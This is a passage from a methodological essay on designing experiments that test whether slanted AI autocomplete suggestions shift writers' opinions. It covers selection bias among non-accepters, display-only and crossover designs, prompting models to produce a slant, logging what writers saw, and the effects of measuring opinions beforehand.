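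Non-accepters and controls may not be comparable even if they do not differ significantly in age, politics or baseline opinion. Montgomery and colleagues point out that failing to detect an imbalance does not show that there is none.

### Principal strata and bounds

A fair comparison is possible in principle. Jiang and colleagues trace the idea to the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin, who proposed in 2002 to sort people into groups, called principal strata, by how they would behave under each possible assignment. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* gives the classic medical example, with four strata: people who would survive with or without the treatment, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. An autocomplete experiment whose control group sees no suggestions has only two strata, because nobody can accept a suggestion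 that never appears. One consists of people who would accept at least one suggestion if they saw them, and the other of people who would accept none.

People belong to a stratum before the experiment starts, even though nobody knows which one. Random assignment therefore divides each stratum fairly between the groups. For this reason, *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on medical trials, treats strata like characteristics measured at baseline. The right comparison is between the non-accepters and the members of the control group who *would have* accepted nothing. But researchers can't identify those members, because nothing they do in the experiment distinguishes them from the rest of the control group.

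If 30% of people who see suggestions accept none, then about 30% of the control group would also have accepted none if they had seen suggestions. Researchers can use trimming bounds to calculate the lowest and highest averages these would-be non-accepters could have. Suppose that 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10% of the control group answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, for an average of 3.0. If the would-be non-accepters are the 30% with the lowest answers, they consist of the 10% who answered 1 and another 20% who answered 2, so their average is (0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2) / 0.30 = 1.67. If they are the 30% with the highest answers, their average is 4.33.

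That range is too wide to be useful. If the non-accepters average 3.2 after seeing suggestions, the exposure effect could be anywhere from −1.13 to +1.53 points, but the whole shift in the standardized-testing experiment was less than half a point. Adding participants would make the estimates of both ends more precise, but it would not narrow the range.

The range shrinks if fewer people accept any suggestions. If 90% of people had accepted none, the same calculation would put their unexposed average between 2.78 and 3.22. Researchers could reduce acceptance by making it awkward, for example by requiring two keystrokes. They can also trim separately among people who gave the same baseline answer, which helps to the extent that the baseline answer predicts the final one.

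Assuming a direction of selection can also put a lower bound on the exposure effect. If the non-accepters leaned no more towards the assistant than the sample as a whole, their unexposed average was at most 3.0, and a final average of 3.2 would mean an exposure effect of at least 0.2. This is the best argument for taking seriously what Dolan reports about the non-accepters in the 2026 study. If they ended up closer to the assistant's position than the control group, and if most of them were opponents of that position, then the comparison understates the effect of exposure. The 2023 data make that direction of selection plausible for social media. It is a less safe assumption for standardized tests, where fluent writers may both like tests and be indifferent to autocomplete.

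*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises a more basic objection, that principal strata concern an unknown subset of the population and that estimating effects within them requires assumptions no experiment could refute. This objection is weaker here than in most medical trials because researchers can see exactly who the non-accepters are in the group with suggestions. But who they are depends on the tool, since better suggestions would leave fewer and different non-accepters.

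Looking only at non-accepters also leaves out a lot of exposure. Someone who accepts five suggestions may see another 150 without using them, and those may shift their opinion too. Non-accepters may be unusually hard to influence, because people who start to find the suggestions convincing are likely to eventually accept one and so leave the group. Even a perfect estimate for non-accepters would therefore not give the exposure effect for everyone.

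### Suggestions that people cannot accept

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, consider experiments that randomize a treatment but only observe the behaviour through which it might work. They show that, with yes-or-no variables, researchers can't even tell from such data whether the effect through that behaviour is positive or negative without further assumptions. To separate the effect of seeing suggestions from the effect of using them, researchers need to control whether writers accept suggestions as well as whether they see them.

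The simplest way to separate the two effects is to show people suggestions they cannot accept. In this display-only design, grey text appears at the cursor as usual, but pressing Tab does not insert it. Researchers then compare everyone who saw suggestions with everyone who did not. This avoids selection bias because they don't have to single out the people who chose not to accept suggestions. The comparison measures the effect of exposure across the whole sample, including people who would have accepted text if they could.

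Some participants will use a suggestion by retyping it word for word instead of accepting it through the interface. Researchers should decide in advance how to report these cases. Dropping these participants would be a mistake, because it would again select people by something they did after being assigned to a condition.

The main worry is that text people cannot accept may affect them differently from text they choose not to accept. Imai and colleagues call the necessary assumption consistency, which requires that an outcome be the same whether a person chose a behaviour or the experimenter imposed it. They illustrate it with a study in which researchers used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the brain while people decided whether to accept unfair offers of money. Every participant wore the same apparatus, and none knew whether it was stimulating their brain.

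The manipulation is harder to hide in an autocomplete experiment. Suppose everyone gets the same instructions, but the key for accepting suggestions silently fails for some people. Those who never press it have the same experience as non-accepters with a working tool, so consistency holds for them. Those who press it find it broken, and may get annoyed or stop reading the suggestions. Telling people at the start that the grey text is only a preview avoids the need for a broken key, but then the text is no longer an offer of help with the sentence. People might read it as commentary or learn to ignore it.

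Researchers could instead discourage people from accepting suggestions without preventing it, using what Imai and colleagues call an encouragement design. They could ask a random half of the participants to write in their own words, or slow down the insertion of accepted text for that half, and leave the accept key working. The tool would still feel ordinary, but researchers would learn the effect of accepting suggestions only for people whose behaviour the encouragement changes. Asking people to use their own words might also make them read the suggestions more warily.

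Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos varied whether people saw text suggestions while captioning photographs. Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write* describes how they compared captions written with suggestions hidden, always visible, or visible only when the system was confident. The slides *Predictive Text Biases Writers* (2021) add that they tuned this last version to show full-word suggestions for about half of the words. People wrote shorter and more predictable captions when they used suggestions. The study measured writing, not opinions, but opinion studies could usefully include a similar intermediate condition. If researchers randomly vary how many suggestions appear, they can see whether more exposure produces a larger shift in opinion without relying on how much each person chose to read or accept.

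### Crossing display with the ability to accept

A display-only group shows whether seeing suggestions is enough to shift opinions. To find out how much of the ordinary shift comes from seeing them, researchers also need a group that can use the suggestions. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) provide a template in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*. In their example, the race of a US Supreme Court nominee may affect support partly because people infer the nominee's party from it. They tell some respondents the party, let others guess, and measure how much of the effect of race remains once party is fixed.

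In a writing experiment, acceptance takes the place of party. Researchers let it vary freely in some groups and fix it at zero in others. With invented averages on a five-point scale, the result might look like this:

| | Tab key works | Tab key disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted suggestions shown | 3.45 | 3.20 |
| No suggestions shown | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The total effect of the tool is 3.45 − 3.00 = 0.45. The effect with acceptance fixed at zero, called a controlled direct effect, is 3.20 − 3.00 = 0.20. The remaining 0.25 disappears when people can't accept suggestions. Acharya and colleagues explain that such a remainder generally combines the effect that runs through the intermediate behaviour with any interaction between that behaviour and the treatment. The interaction drops out if the behaviour in the control group always equals the level at which the researcher fixes it, which is true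 here because people who see no suggestions accept none. If consistency also holds, the 0.25 points are the contribution of acceptance.

The two cells in the bottom row are the same condition, because it doesn't matter whether the Tab key works when no suggestions appear. Three groups are therefore enough: no suggestions, display only, and an ordinary assistant. The fourth is worth keeping if researchers want to test whether merely telling people about an autocomplete feature affects their answers.

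Disabling the key also changes what people see. Someone who would have accepted half a sentence now has to type it, so they spend longer on the essay and probably see more suggestions. Their text also develops differently, so the assistant suggests different continuations. The exposure effect of 0.20 might therefore overstate the effect of seeing suggestions in ordinary use, and researchers should compare how much suggested text each group was shown.

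Having each person write twice, once under each condition, would reduce the number of participants needed. Imai and colleagues describe such a crossover design, which requires that the first session not affect answers in the second. That is a poor assumption for a study of whether writing sessions change people's opinions.

### Static lists and played-back suggestions

In the standardized-testing experiment, the list of arguments shifted opinions less than autocomplete did, which might seem to count against the claim that exposure is enough to shift them.

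Whether the list result counts against an exposure effect depends on what exposure means. The result is good evidence against the claim that the arguments alone produce the whole shift, however people come across them. The claim that matters for writing tools is that seeing suggestions at the cursor while writing shifts opinions even if people use none of them. People who read the list never had that experience, so their weaker shift is compatible with a large exposure effect, a small one or none.

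The list's effect is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the exposure effect. Suppose the list shifted opinions by 0.25 points and autocomplete by 0.45. The difference of 0.20 could come entirely from accepting suggestions, or entirely from seeing the arguments repeatedly while choosing what to write. In the second case, a display-only tool would produce the full 0.45. But people may read a list carefully and barely glance at grey text, so a display-only tool could also produce less than 0.25. Dolan does not report whether the people who read the list shifted compared with the control group. If they did, exposure to arguments in some form was enough for some shift, which is a more modest claim than the one about autocomplete.

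Adding a display-only group would make the list much more informative. Comparing the list with display-only suggestions would measure the effect of the text's timing, repetition and position, and comparing display-only suggestions with an ordinary assistant would measure the effect of accepting suggestions.

In both autocomplete groups, writers would still partly determine which suggestions they see, because the suggestions continue their own text. Researchers can prevent this by showing a new writer suggestions recorded from another writer's session on the same question. If they choose the recording at random, its content cannot depend on the new writer's opinions. Any tendency to write about the topics in the recording must then come from seeing it, which would resolve the ambiguity in the logs that Bhat and colleagues analyzed.

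Played-back suggestions no longer fit the writer's text. A continuation of somebody else's half-finished sentence looks like an error, and people will quickly stop reading the suggestions. Playing back only whole sentences, when the writer has just finished one, would reduce the problem, though the suggestions would still sometimes repeat a point the writer had already made. An opinion shift under playback would be fairly strong evidence that seeing slanted text matters, but a null result would be hard to interpret, because writers may have ignored suggestions that fit poorly.

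Researchers could also show people who write nothing a video of a whole writing session. This separates the effect of seeing the suggestions from the effect of composing an essay. But viewers have no sentence of their own to finish, so this design removes much of what might make autocomplete different from a list of suggestions.

### What the control group should see

Comparing people who write with a slanted tool to a control group with no suggestions measures the overall effect of writing with the tool, but it does not isolate the effect of the slant. The suggestions also interrupt people, take time to read and may make the task feel easier or more irritating, and any of these could affect the survey answers.

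Researchers can deal with this by showing the control group neutral suggestions, so that both groups see grey text, as in the hiring experiment. Liu and colleagues could write neutral phrases about a job applicant fairly easily. Neutral suggestions about the death penalty are harder to write, because a continuation that takes no side may be so bland that people stop reading it. The groups would then differ in how much attention they paid to the suggestions, as well as in the slant of the suggestions they saw.

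Balanced suggestions, with arguments from both sides, are more likely to hold people's attention, but they also change what the comparison measures. If one group sees ten arguments for testing and the other sees five for and five against, the difference between their answers reflects both the extra favourable arguments and the missing critical ones. Balanced suggestions may also have an effect of their own, such as making people less certain. Adding a group that sees no suggestions would test this.

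Comparing only the non-accepters is still invalid if the control group can accept its neutral or balanced suggestions. An opponent of testing might accept a neutral phrase but reject every slanted one, and so would count as a non-accepter only in the group shown slanted suggestions. The interaction in the two-by-two design also returns, because people in the control group can now accept suggestions.

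The most convincing way to measure the exposure effect is probably to compare two display-only groups whose suggestions have opposite slants. Both groups see the same amount of grey text that they cannot use, so general irritation or distraction should affect them about equally. People annoyed by useless suggestions might still turn against the view those suggestions favour, but that would shrink or reverse the difference between the groups. A clear difference in the direction of the suggestions would therefore be hard to attribute to the disabled Tab key. A third group with no suggestions would show whether one slant moved opinions more than the other, and a fourth with a working Tab key would show how much accepting suggestions adds to the effect.

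## Preparing the suggestions and recording what writers saw

An experiment on exposure needs suggestions with a known slant and a record of which ones appeared on screen. Live autocomplete makes both difficult because the model continues whatever the writer has typed, so participants see different suggestions.

### Choosing what appears, and when

A strong slant does not necessarily produce a large shift. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) asked 14 students and recent graduates in India to review films with an assistant trained on either favourable or unfavourable reviews. Some writers whose opinion was a little milder than the assistant's moved towards it. One, who had not thought a film was that bad, kept getting negative suggestions and said afterwards, "I was convinced". Writers who flatly disagreed with the assistant mostly dismissed it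 and got annoyed. Fourteen people are too few to show how the effect depends on the strength of the slant, but researchers could test this by randomly varying the share of suggestions that take the assigned side, for instance 60%, 80% or 100%.

Suggestion length varies widely between experiments. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, describes a range from single words to whole paragraphs and cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions may have more influence on the opinions people express. A long suggestion can include a reason as well as a claim, but it takes longer to read. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a ten-word suggestion takes two and a half seconds, and each 24-word phrase in the standardized-testing experiment takes six.

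The delay before a suggestion appears affects what the writer is thinking about when they see it. The film-review study used a delay of 300 milliseconds because even slow typists in a pilot left less time than that between keystrokes, so a longer gap usually meant the writer had paused. Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions had less effect on writers who already had a sentence in mind, while writers with nothing in mind often took up the suggested topic. A short delay therefore probably gives suggestions more influence, because writers see them before they have finished thinking.

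Suggestions appear only when writers pause, so writers partly control how many they see. One person interviewed for *Reactive Writers* typed fast to keep the assistant from interrupting. People who do this probably like the suggestions less than others do, so comparing people by how many suggestions they saw has the same selection problem as comparing them by how often they accepted suggestions. Researchers can instead generate a suggestion at every pause and show each participant a randomly assigned share of them. They should also leave out the button that requests another suggestion, which the 2023 experiment included.

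Pre-written suggestions are easier to control than live ones. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, used one AI-generated suggestion per task, checked it in advance, and showed it to everyone who got help with that task. A fixed text works in a panel beside the essay but rarely fits a half-finished sentence at the cursor. One compromise is a bank of pre-written arguments. The program draws one at random, and a live model rewrites only its opening words so that it continues the writer's sentence.

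### Steering the model and checking the result

Jakesch and colleagues steered GPT-3 with two hidden instructions. They placed the first before the participant's text. It contained the discussion question and a request to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. In early trials this worked until a writer argued strongly for the other side, and then the model's continuations took the writer's side. The researchers therefore added a second instruction just before the participant's last sentence, asking for one sentence that continued the essay and explained why social media is good (or bad). They also tried fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, but the fine-tuned models did not consistently produce the intended opinion.

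Newer models follow instructions better, so a single prompt may be enough. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) uses a prompt that gives GPT-4o the essay topic and requests a continuation of at most ten words that makes sense inline. This prompt names no side, so it could serve the control group, and adding one sentence that names a side would make a slanted assistant. The control suggestions still need checking, since a model may favour one side without being told to.

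To check the slant in the 2023 experiment, judges labelled a sample of the suggestions that participants had seen. When the model wrote a full sentence, 86% of the suggestions were slanted as intended and 8% were balanced. When it completed a sentence that the participant had begun, only 62% were slanted as intended and 19% described social media as both good and bad.

The gap makes sense, because it is hard to continue "The worst thing about social media is" favourably. In the film-review study, sentiment-classification software labelled 76% of the favourable model's continuations as positive and 78% of the unfavourable model's as negative. Bhat and colleagues attribute the rest to the model keeping its continuations coherent with the text it was given. Some of the misses may also be labelling errors. The classifier was about 90% accurate, and when several judges in the 2023 experiment labelled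 the same sentence from a participant's post, they agreed 84% of the time.

These averages can hide a difference between participants. People who disagree with the assistant begin more sentences that argue against it, so they probably receive more suggestions that take their own side. Suppose everyone sees 40 suggestions, of which 80% take the intended side for people who agree with the assistant and 50% for people who disagree. The first group sees 32 slanted suggestions and the second sees 20. If the second group's opinions shift less, a researcher might conclude that opponents are harder to persuade, when the cause was a weaker treatment. Jakesch and colleagues report the rates only for all participants combined, so we don't know how large this difference was in their experiment.

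Researchers should report the slant separately for people with different baseline opinions. A language model can label every suggestion in the logs, with people checking a random sample. Labellers need to see the writer's preceding text, because a fragment like "is that it never stops" means nothing alone. They should not know which assistant produced the suggestion. The program could also label each suggestion before showing it and replace any that takes the wrong side. That would make the slant more equal across writers, but those who disagree with the assistant's side would then see more suggestions that clash with their own sentences, and might stop reading them.

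### What to log

| Record | Details that are easy to miss |
|---|---|
| Text shown | The exact letters that appeared, and what the writer had typed by then |
| Time on screen | Start and end times, and whether that part of the page was visible |
| Acceptance | Which words the writer inserted, and any suggested words they retyped by hand |
| Later deletion | Which accepted words survived into the final text |
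| Reuse | Wording and ideas that the writer's own sentences share with unused suggestions |

If suggestions appear letter by letter, as they did in the 2023 experiment, the log has to record separately what the model returned and what the writer could see. A participant who resumes typing after one second may have seen four words of a thirty-word suggestion. *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a thorough example of how to record the position on the page. The software recorded which lines of text were visible and how much of each line, along with every edit and the position of the mouse about ten times a second.

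Reuse is the hardest item to measure, because people who write about the same question use many of the same words and ideas anyway. Welzel and Vincent dealt with this by scoring *every* text against the suggestion for its task, including texts by people who never saw that suggestion. Their 47 participants each did two writing tasks about a short story by O. Henry, one of them with a suggestion. One of their four measures, the Jaccard similarity, compares vocabulary:

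J = (number of different words that appear in both texts) / (number of different words that appear in either text)

The average was 0.108 for people who saw the suggestion and 0.093 for people who did not. The other measures covered sentence structure, sentiment and meaning. On the scale for meaning, where 1 is the maximum, the averages were 0.676 and 0.642, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the scores of people who saw no suggestion, a researcher might have mistaken the 0.676 for evidence of heavy borrowing.

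Most of these participants (37 of 47) said they had used the suggestion, so the differences would probably be smaller for unused suggestions. Measures of wording miss ideas that writers borrow but rephrase, so researchers also need to label topics or arguments.

### What time on screen says about reading

The time a suggestion stays on screen limits how much of it a writer can read. If it disappears after half a second, the writer can read about two words. But a suggestion that stays up for ten seconds may still go unread if the writer looks away. Accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that the writer read it, either. One writer in the *Reactive Writers* interviews read the first few suggestions completely, came to trust the assistant, and then began pressing Tab to accept suggestions without reading to the end.

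Eye tracking shows where people look, which is closer to reading but not the same. *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025) reports interviews with people who dictated text that appeared on a screen as they spoke. One said, "I look (at the text), but I don't read," because speaking took all their attention. Others looked up when something on the screen suddenly changed, and a grey suggestion appearing at the cursor is that kind of change. Researchers would therefore need to check that the writer's eyes moved along the words of the suggestion. Even then, a small measurement error can assign a glance to the wrong text, because the suggestion sits right beside the writer's last word.

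Memory questions test whether people took anything in. Mei and colleagues had 62 people draft a notice or a post with a chatbot, then asked each person multiple-choice questions about facts in their own final draft. They answered 74% correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so they probably knew the answer about two-thirds of the time, which is not very high for a text they had just finished.

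People were only modestly more likely to recognise facts that had been visible for longer. Among facts they had done little with (few clicks, edits or return visits), they recognised an estimated 67.0% of those visible for a short time and 75.3% of those visible for a long time. They recognised an estimated 81.8% of facts that had been visible for a long time and that they had also worked on. The researchers also tried to predict which facts each person would recognise. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, a model using ordinary statistics such as visible time, scrolling and clicks scored 62%. Their own system, which followed each fact through the chat and successive drafts, scored 81%. These results cover only information that people had kept in their text, and people probably remember rejected suggestions less well.

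For unused suggestions, researchers could show participants some arguments that had appeared on their screen and some equally plausible ones that had not, and ask which they had seen. If participants say they saw 55% of the arguments that had appeared and 40% of those that had not, the 15-point difference is a rough measure of what they noticed. These questions draw attention to the suggestions, so they should come after the opinion questions. Researchers should not exclude people who fail them, because that would again select participants by something that happened after assignment. A person can also forget having seen an argument and still be influenced by it.

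### How writers respond to suggestions

In the 19 replay interviews for *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues paused the replay at certain moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

The researchers conclude that inline suggestions change the order of the steps in writing. Writers normally search their memory for an idea and then put it into words. When suggestions appeared at every pause, many writers first judged the suggestion and then drew on their own experience to support, adjust or answer it. One of them said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers mostly accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it or if it at least did not contradict their views.

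Rejected suggestions also affected what people wrote. Besides the critic of social media who kept answering the assistant's praise, another participant wrote negatively about a suggested topic because the suggestion "made me want to push back at it". The interviews are good evidence that this happens, but they don't show how often. Questions such as "What did this suggestion make you think?" also imply that it made the person think something, and people asked to explain a replayed moment may supply a thought they did not have at the time.

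The researchers also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, after removing faulty records and outliers. Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group. This suggests that dealing with suggestions used up much of the time they saved on typing.

Bhat and colleagues seem too confident that writers spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions. They subtracted a simulated 72 seconds for the control group from the 109 to 112 seconds that suggestions were on screen. The simulated time depends on the assumed delay, and for someone who pauses 30 times, changing the delay by half a second changes the total by 15 seconds. Writers may also have spent some of the extra time waiting for the letters to appear or pressing Tab word by word.

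To study ideas, the researchers used language models to sort the essays and suggestions into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and contact with friends and family. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. With accepted text excluded, the odds ratio was 1.65 (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 1.82). If 20% of people would write about loneliness without seeing a suggestion on it, an odds ratio of 1.65 means that 29% would after seeing one. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words about it in the essay, about 1.95 of which people typed themselves.

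### Rejected suggestions that return later

The film-review study shows how a writer can reject a suggestion but later express its idea in their own words. Bhat and colleagues asked writers to think aloud as they wrote and then comment on a recording of the session. They found that writers "stored" some suggestions for later, either in memory or in the text editor.

The assistant suggested saying that a film's writing was pretty good to one participant, who disagreed but noticed the word "writing" and wrote that the writing was weird. Another participant had begun a sentence about the two main characters when the assistant suggested that they were different from each other. This participant named the characters and then explained at some length how different they were. The participant said that they would probably have given a general description without the suggestion. A third participant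 borrowed only the pattern of a suggestion, a list of short phrases like "great acting", and filled it with different praise.

A log would record no acceptance in any of these cases. A search for shared wording might catch the second but would probably miss the others. Writers can reuse a suggestion several sentences later, so researchers need to search the rest of the essay, not just the next sentence. The 14 writers' think-aloud accounts are better evidence than logs of where an idea came from, though thinking aloud may have made the writers pay more attention to the suggestions.

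### Whether the idea came from the writer or the model

The odds ratio of 1.65 could arise because the suggestions gave people ideas, or because the model only suggested more of what they were already saying.

Suppose that suggestions have no influence at all. Of 200 people, 100 were always going to write about loneliness and 100 were not. Because the model picks up on what people type, 62 of the first hundred see a suggestion about loneliness, compared with 50 of the second:

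| | Saw a suggestion about loneliness | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about loneliness | 62 | 38 |
| Did not write about it | 50 | 50 |

The odds ratio is (62 × 50) / (38 × 50) = 1.63, almost the same as the published figure, even though nobody took an idea from a suggestion. A fairly weak tendency of the model to follow the writer is enough to produce this ratio.

The estimate of 1.95 words per suggestion could also be too high or too low. Bhat and colleagues predicted the number of self-written words on a topic only from the number of suggestions on that topic. Some topics, such as contact with friends, come up often in both people's writing and the model's. People who write longer essays also tend to see more suggestions and type more words on every topic. Both patterns would create a positive relationship even if the suggestions had no influence. Accepted suggestions could bias the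 estimate downward, since a person who accepts a sentence about addiction no longer needs to type one.

The analysis adds up topics over the whole session, so it ignores whether a topic appeared first in a suggestion or in the writer's own text. Counting only suggestions that raised a topic before the writer did would help, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because autocomplete is supposed to anticipate what the writer will say. Someone who types "My daughter spends every evening" may be about to complain about phone addiction, and the model may suggest that. The suggestion would come first in the log, even though the writer already had the idea.

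The 2023 experiment partly addresses this problem because it assigned slants at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and with randomly assigned groups of this size, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But those essays include suggestions that people accepted. The logs are public, so researchers could compare only the words people wrote themselves, though people who accepted suggestions would still have had less left to type.

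Randomly assigning the topics of the suggestions would show whether they affect what participants write about. For example, an assistant that criticises social media could have a list of six harms, including loneliness and addiction. Before each participant starts, the program randomly picks three of the six and instructs the model to suggest only those. Half of the participants are then due to see suggestions about loneliness and half are not. If 40% of the first half and 32% of the second write about loneliness in their own words, the suggestions account for the difference of 8 percentage points, give or take the margin of error. The participants' own plans cannot explain the difference, because the program picked the topics at random before they typed anything.

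Researchers should compare people by the topics they were assigned, even if the model's suggestions were sometimes off topic. They should prevent participants from accepting suggested text, so that it doesn't replace sentences they would have typed. They should also record which side the writer took, since a writer who rebuts a suggestion reuses its idea but rejects its opinion.

The closest precedent is *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (Poddar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 200 people introduced themselves to others with the help of an assistant. The researchers had fine-tuned the model to favour one of three topics: interests, work or hospitality. They conclude that such assistants may change what their users talk about. The same method could be used for arguments about public issues, though these are very different from self-introductions.

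In a variant closer to ordinary autocomplete, the program generates a suggestion at every pause, randomly shows or hides it, and logs it either way. Hidden suggestions follow the writer's text as closely as visible ones, so researchers can use them to estimate how often people would have written about the suggested topic anyway. However, a writer who saw a suggestion about loneliness two minutes ago may use the idea just after the program has hidden another one, which makes the visible suggestions look less influential than they were. Assigning topics for the whole session avoids this problem, but the suggestions will fit some sentences less well.

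## Measuring opinions beforehand without giving away the purpose

Researchers learn more from an experiment on opinions if they measure what people think before the writing task. Much of the difference between two people's final answers existed before either saw a suggestion, and a baseline lets researchers subtract it. The baseline also shows who changed their opinion and in which direction, and it lets researchers compare non-accepters with similar members of the control group.

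But asking people for their opinion beforehand can change how they respond later. People who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to look consistent. Someone who answers a question about standardized tests, writes about them with an assistant that keeps praising the tests, and then answers the same question again can probably guess the purpose of the study.

Researchers can ask for people's opinions weeks before the session or at its start, ask people afterwards to recall their earlier opinions, or skip the baseline entirely. Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of the average shift even without a baseline, so skipping it is reasonable in a large study that only needs the average. However, researchers then can't tell which people changed their opinions.

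### Why recalled opinions mislead

Jakesch and colleagues asked people at the end of the study to recall their earlier opinions, and the assistants had shifted these answers by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment had made the groups' real prior opinions equal, apart from chance, so the shift came from people misremembering.

People probably reconstruct an earlier opinion partly from their present one. Someone who has just said in a survey that social media is good may also be reluctant to report that they thought the opposite ten minutes earlier.

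This bias is large compared with the measured effect. Each assistant group's final answers differed from the control group's by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the 14% figure also compares one assistant group with the control group, subtracting recalled opinions from final ones would leave a shift of only about 0.06 standard deviations, and a researcher might conclude that the suggestions did almost nothing. If it compares the two assistant groups with each other, the subtraction would remove about a third of the gap between them.

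Relying on recall can also put people in the wrong category. Someone who opposed social media until the assistant's suggestions changed their mind may remember having always liked it, and would then be counted as having agreed with the assistant from the start. If such people accepted many suggestions, misclassifying them would exaggerate how much more people accept from an assistant whose suggestions match their views.

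### Asking at the start of the session

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared experiments that ask for an opinion more than once with experiments that ask only at the end. Across six studies, the designs tended to give the same results, and asking more than once made those results much more precise. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, cite a count of 83 peer-reviewed studies that, within four years, used the 2021 paper to justify asking more than once.

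A larger test did find a distortion. For *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) gave six well-known experiments to 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Each person took all six, and opinion was measured once in two of them, chosen at random, and twice in the other four. In three of the six experiments, each person saw only one version of the material, as in an autocomplete experiment. One of these gave people either favourable or unfavourable information about genetically modified organisms. Measuring opinion beforehand reduced the gap between the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.162 to 0.129 in one panel, from 0.180 to 0.162 in another and from 0.144 to 0.124 in the third.

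Averaged over all the experiments, asking twice shrank the effects by 20% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). It also cut the standard error, which determines the width of the confidence interval, by about half. The reduction in standard error was smaller, between 31% and 48%, in the three experiments that resemble an autocomplete experiment. The other three, which showed everyone both versions of a question, gained the most precision.

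Whether this is a good trade depends on the size of the study. Suppose the true shift is 0.20 standard deviations and each group has 250 people. Without a baseline, the estimate typically misses the truth by about 0.09, entirely through chance. With one, chance error falls by 40% to about 0.054, but the shift itself shrinks by 0.04. The two errors combine to a typical miss of 0.067, which is better. Above roughly 800 people per group the ranking reverses, because more participants reduce chance error and leave the shrinkage as it was. (The effect without a baseline is the one to aim for, since people who sit down to write an email have not just answered a survey question about its subject.)

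Jordan and colleagues still recommend baselines for most survey experiments, but none of the six experiments asked people to write anything. A participant who ticks "no" and then has to write an essay has a position to defend, and may read every suggestion with that in mind. The shrinkage in an autocomplete experiment could well be more than 20%.

Pressure to be consistent is a plausible reason why asking for opinions beforehand can shrink the measured effects. Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their opinion had changed since the first question. Among those who judged this correctly, the baseline question shrank the effects by 54%, compared with 2% among those who did not. However, this comparison groups people by something they reported after the treatment, which can bias the result, and the researchers call it suggestive. Many people seem to forget their first answer, since half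 of those whose answers changed said their opinion had stayed the same.

Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage. The number of intervening items ranged from none to about twenty, and each additional item was associated with slightly more shrinkage, about 1.4% of the average effect. For avoiding this problem, a baseline at the start of a session is therefore no safer than one just before the writing task. The gaps tested lasted only minutes, though, so we can't tell from them what happens over three weeks.

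### Asking weeks earlier

Researchers can ask the opinion question several weeks before the writing session, as in the 2026 experiment with four topics. People are then less likely to remember their answers, and nothing in the session refers to the earlier question. The question can be part of a general survey on a dozen public issues, where people have no reason to notice it.

Some people will not return for the second session. If researchers assign participants to groups only when that session starts, these dropouts narrow the range of people to whom the results apply but do not make the groups unequal. A gap of several weeks also reduces precision, because opinions can change in that time and the baseline then predicts the final answer less well. If the correlation between the two answers falls from 0.8 to 0.6, adjusting for the baseline reduces the standard error by 20% instead of 40%.

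Individual changes also become harder to interpret, because a writer who moves from 2 to 3 over three weeks may have read an article or talked to a teacher. The control group shows how much movement of this kind to expect on average, but not why a particular writer moved. Even so, this is probably the best of the four choices for a study that can run two sessions, because it records real prior opinions well before the writing.

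### The Solomon four-group design

Researchers can also test whether their own baseline changes the result. The Solomon four-group design, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, randomly varies both the treatment and the baseline question. With invented average answers on a five-point scale, the final survey might look like this:

| | Slanted assistant | No assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
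| Asked beforehand | 3.41 | 3.05 | 0.36 |
| Not asked beforehand | 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.45 |

In the column without an assistant, being asked beforehand raises the average from 3.00 to 3.05. An equal change in both columns would cancel when researchers subtract one group from the other, but the changes differ. In the last column, the assistant shifts opinions by 0.45 points among people who had no baseline question and by 0.36 among those who had one, so the baseline question shrinks the effect by 0.09 points, or 20%.

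This difference between two differences is very hard to measure. With 250 people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 1.2, its margin of error is about 0.30 points. The result would be −0.09 plus or minus 0.30, which is compatible with both no distortion and a baseline that removes most of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a distortion of 0.09 from the final answers alone, researchers would need more than 20,000 people.

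A non-significant result therefore does not prove the baseline harmless. Liu and Zhang show this for a related design, in which everyone receives both treatments in a random order and the first may affect the response to the second. They took real data in which the effect was about 0.28 on a three-point scale and subtracted 0.20 from the second answers of people who had received the treatments in one of the two orders. The usual test for such carryover still did not detect it. Liu and Zhang also show that researchers who run this test first, and combine their data only if it detects no carryover, typically get confidence intervals that are too narrow. They recommend justifying the assumption of no carryover on substantive grounds and reporting how large a violation would overturn the conclusion.

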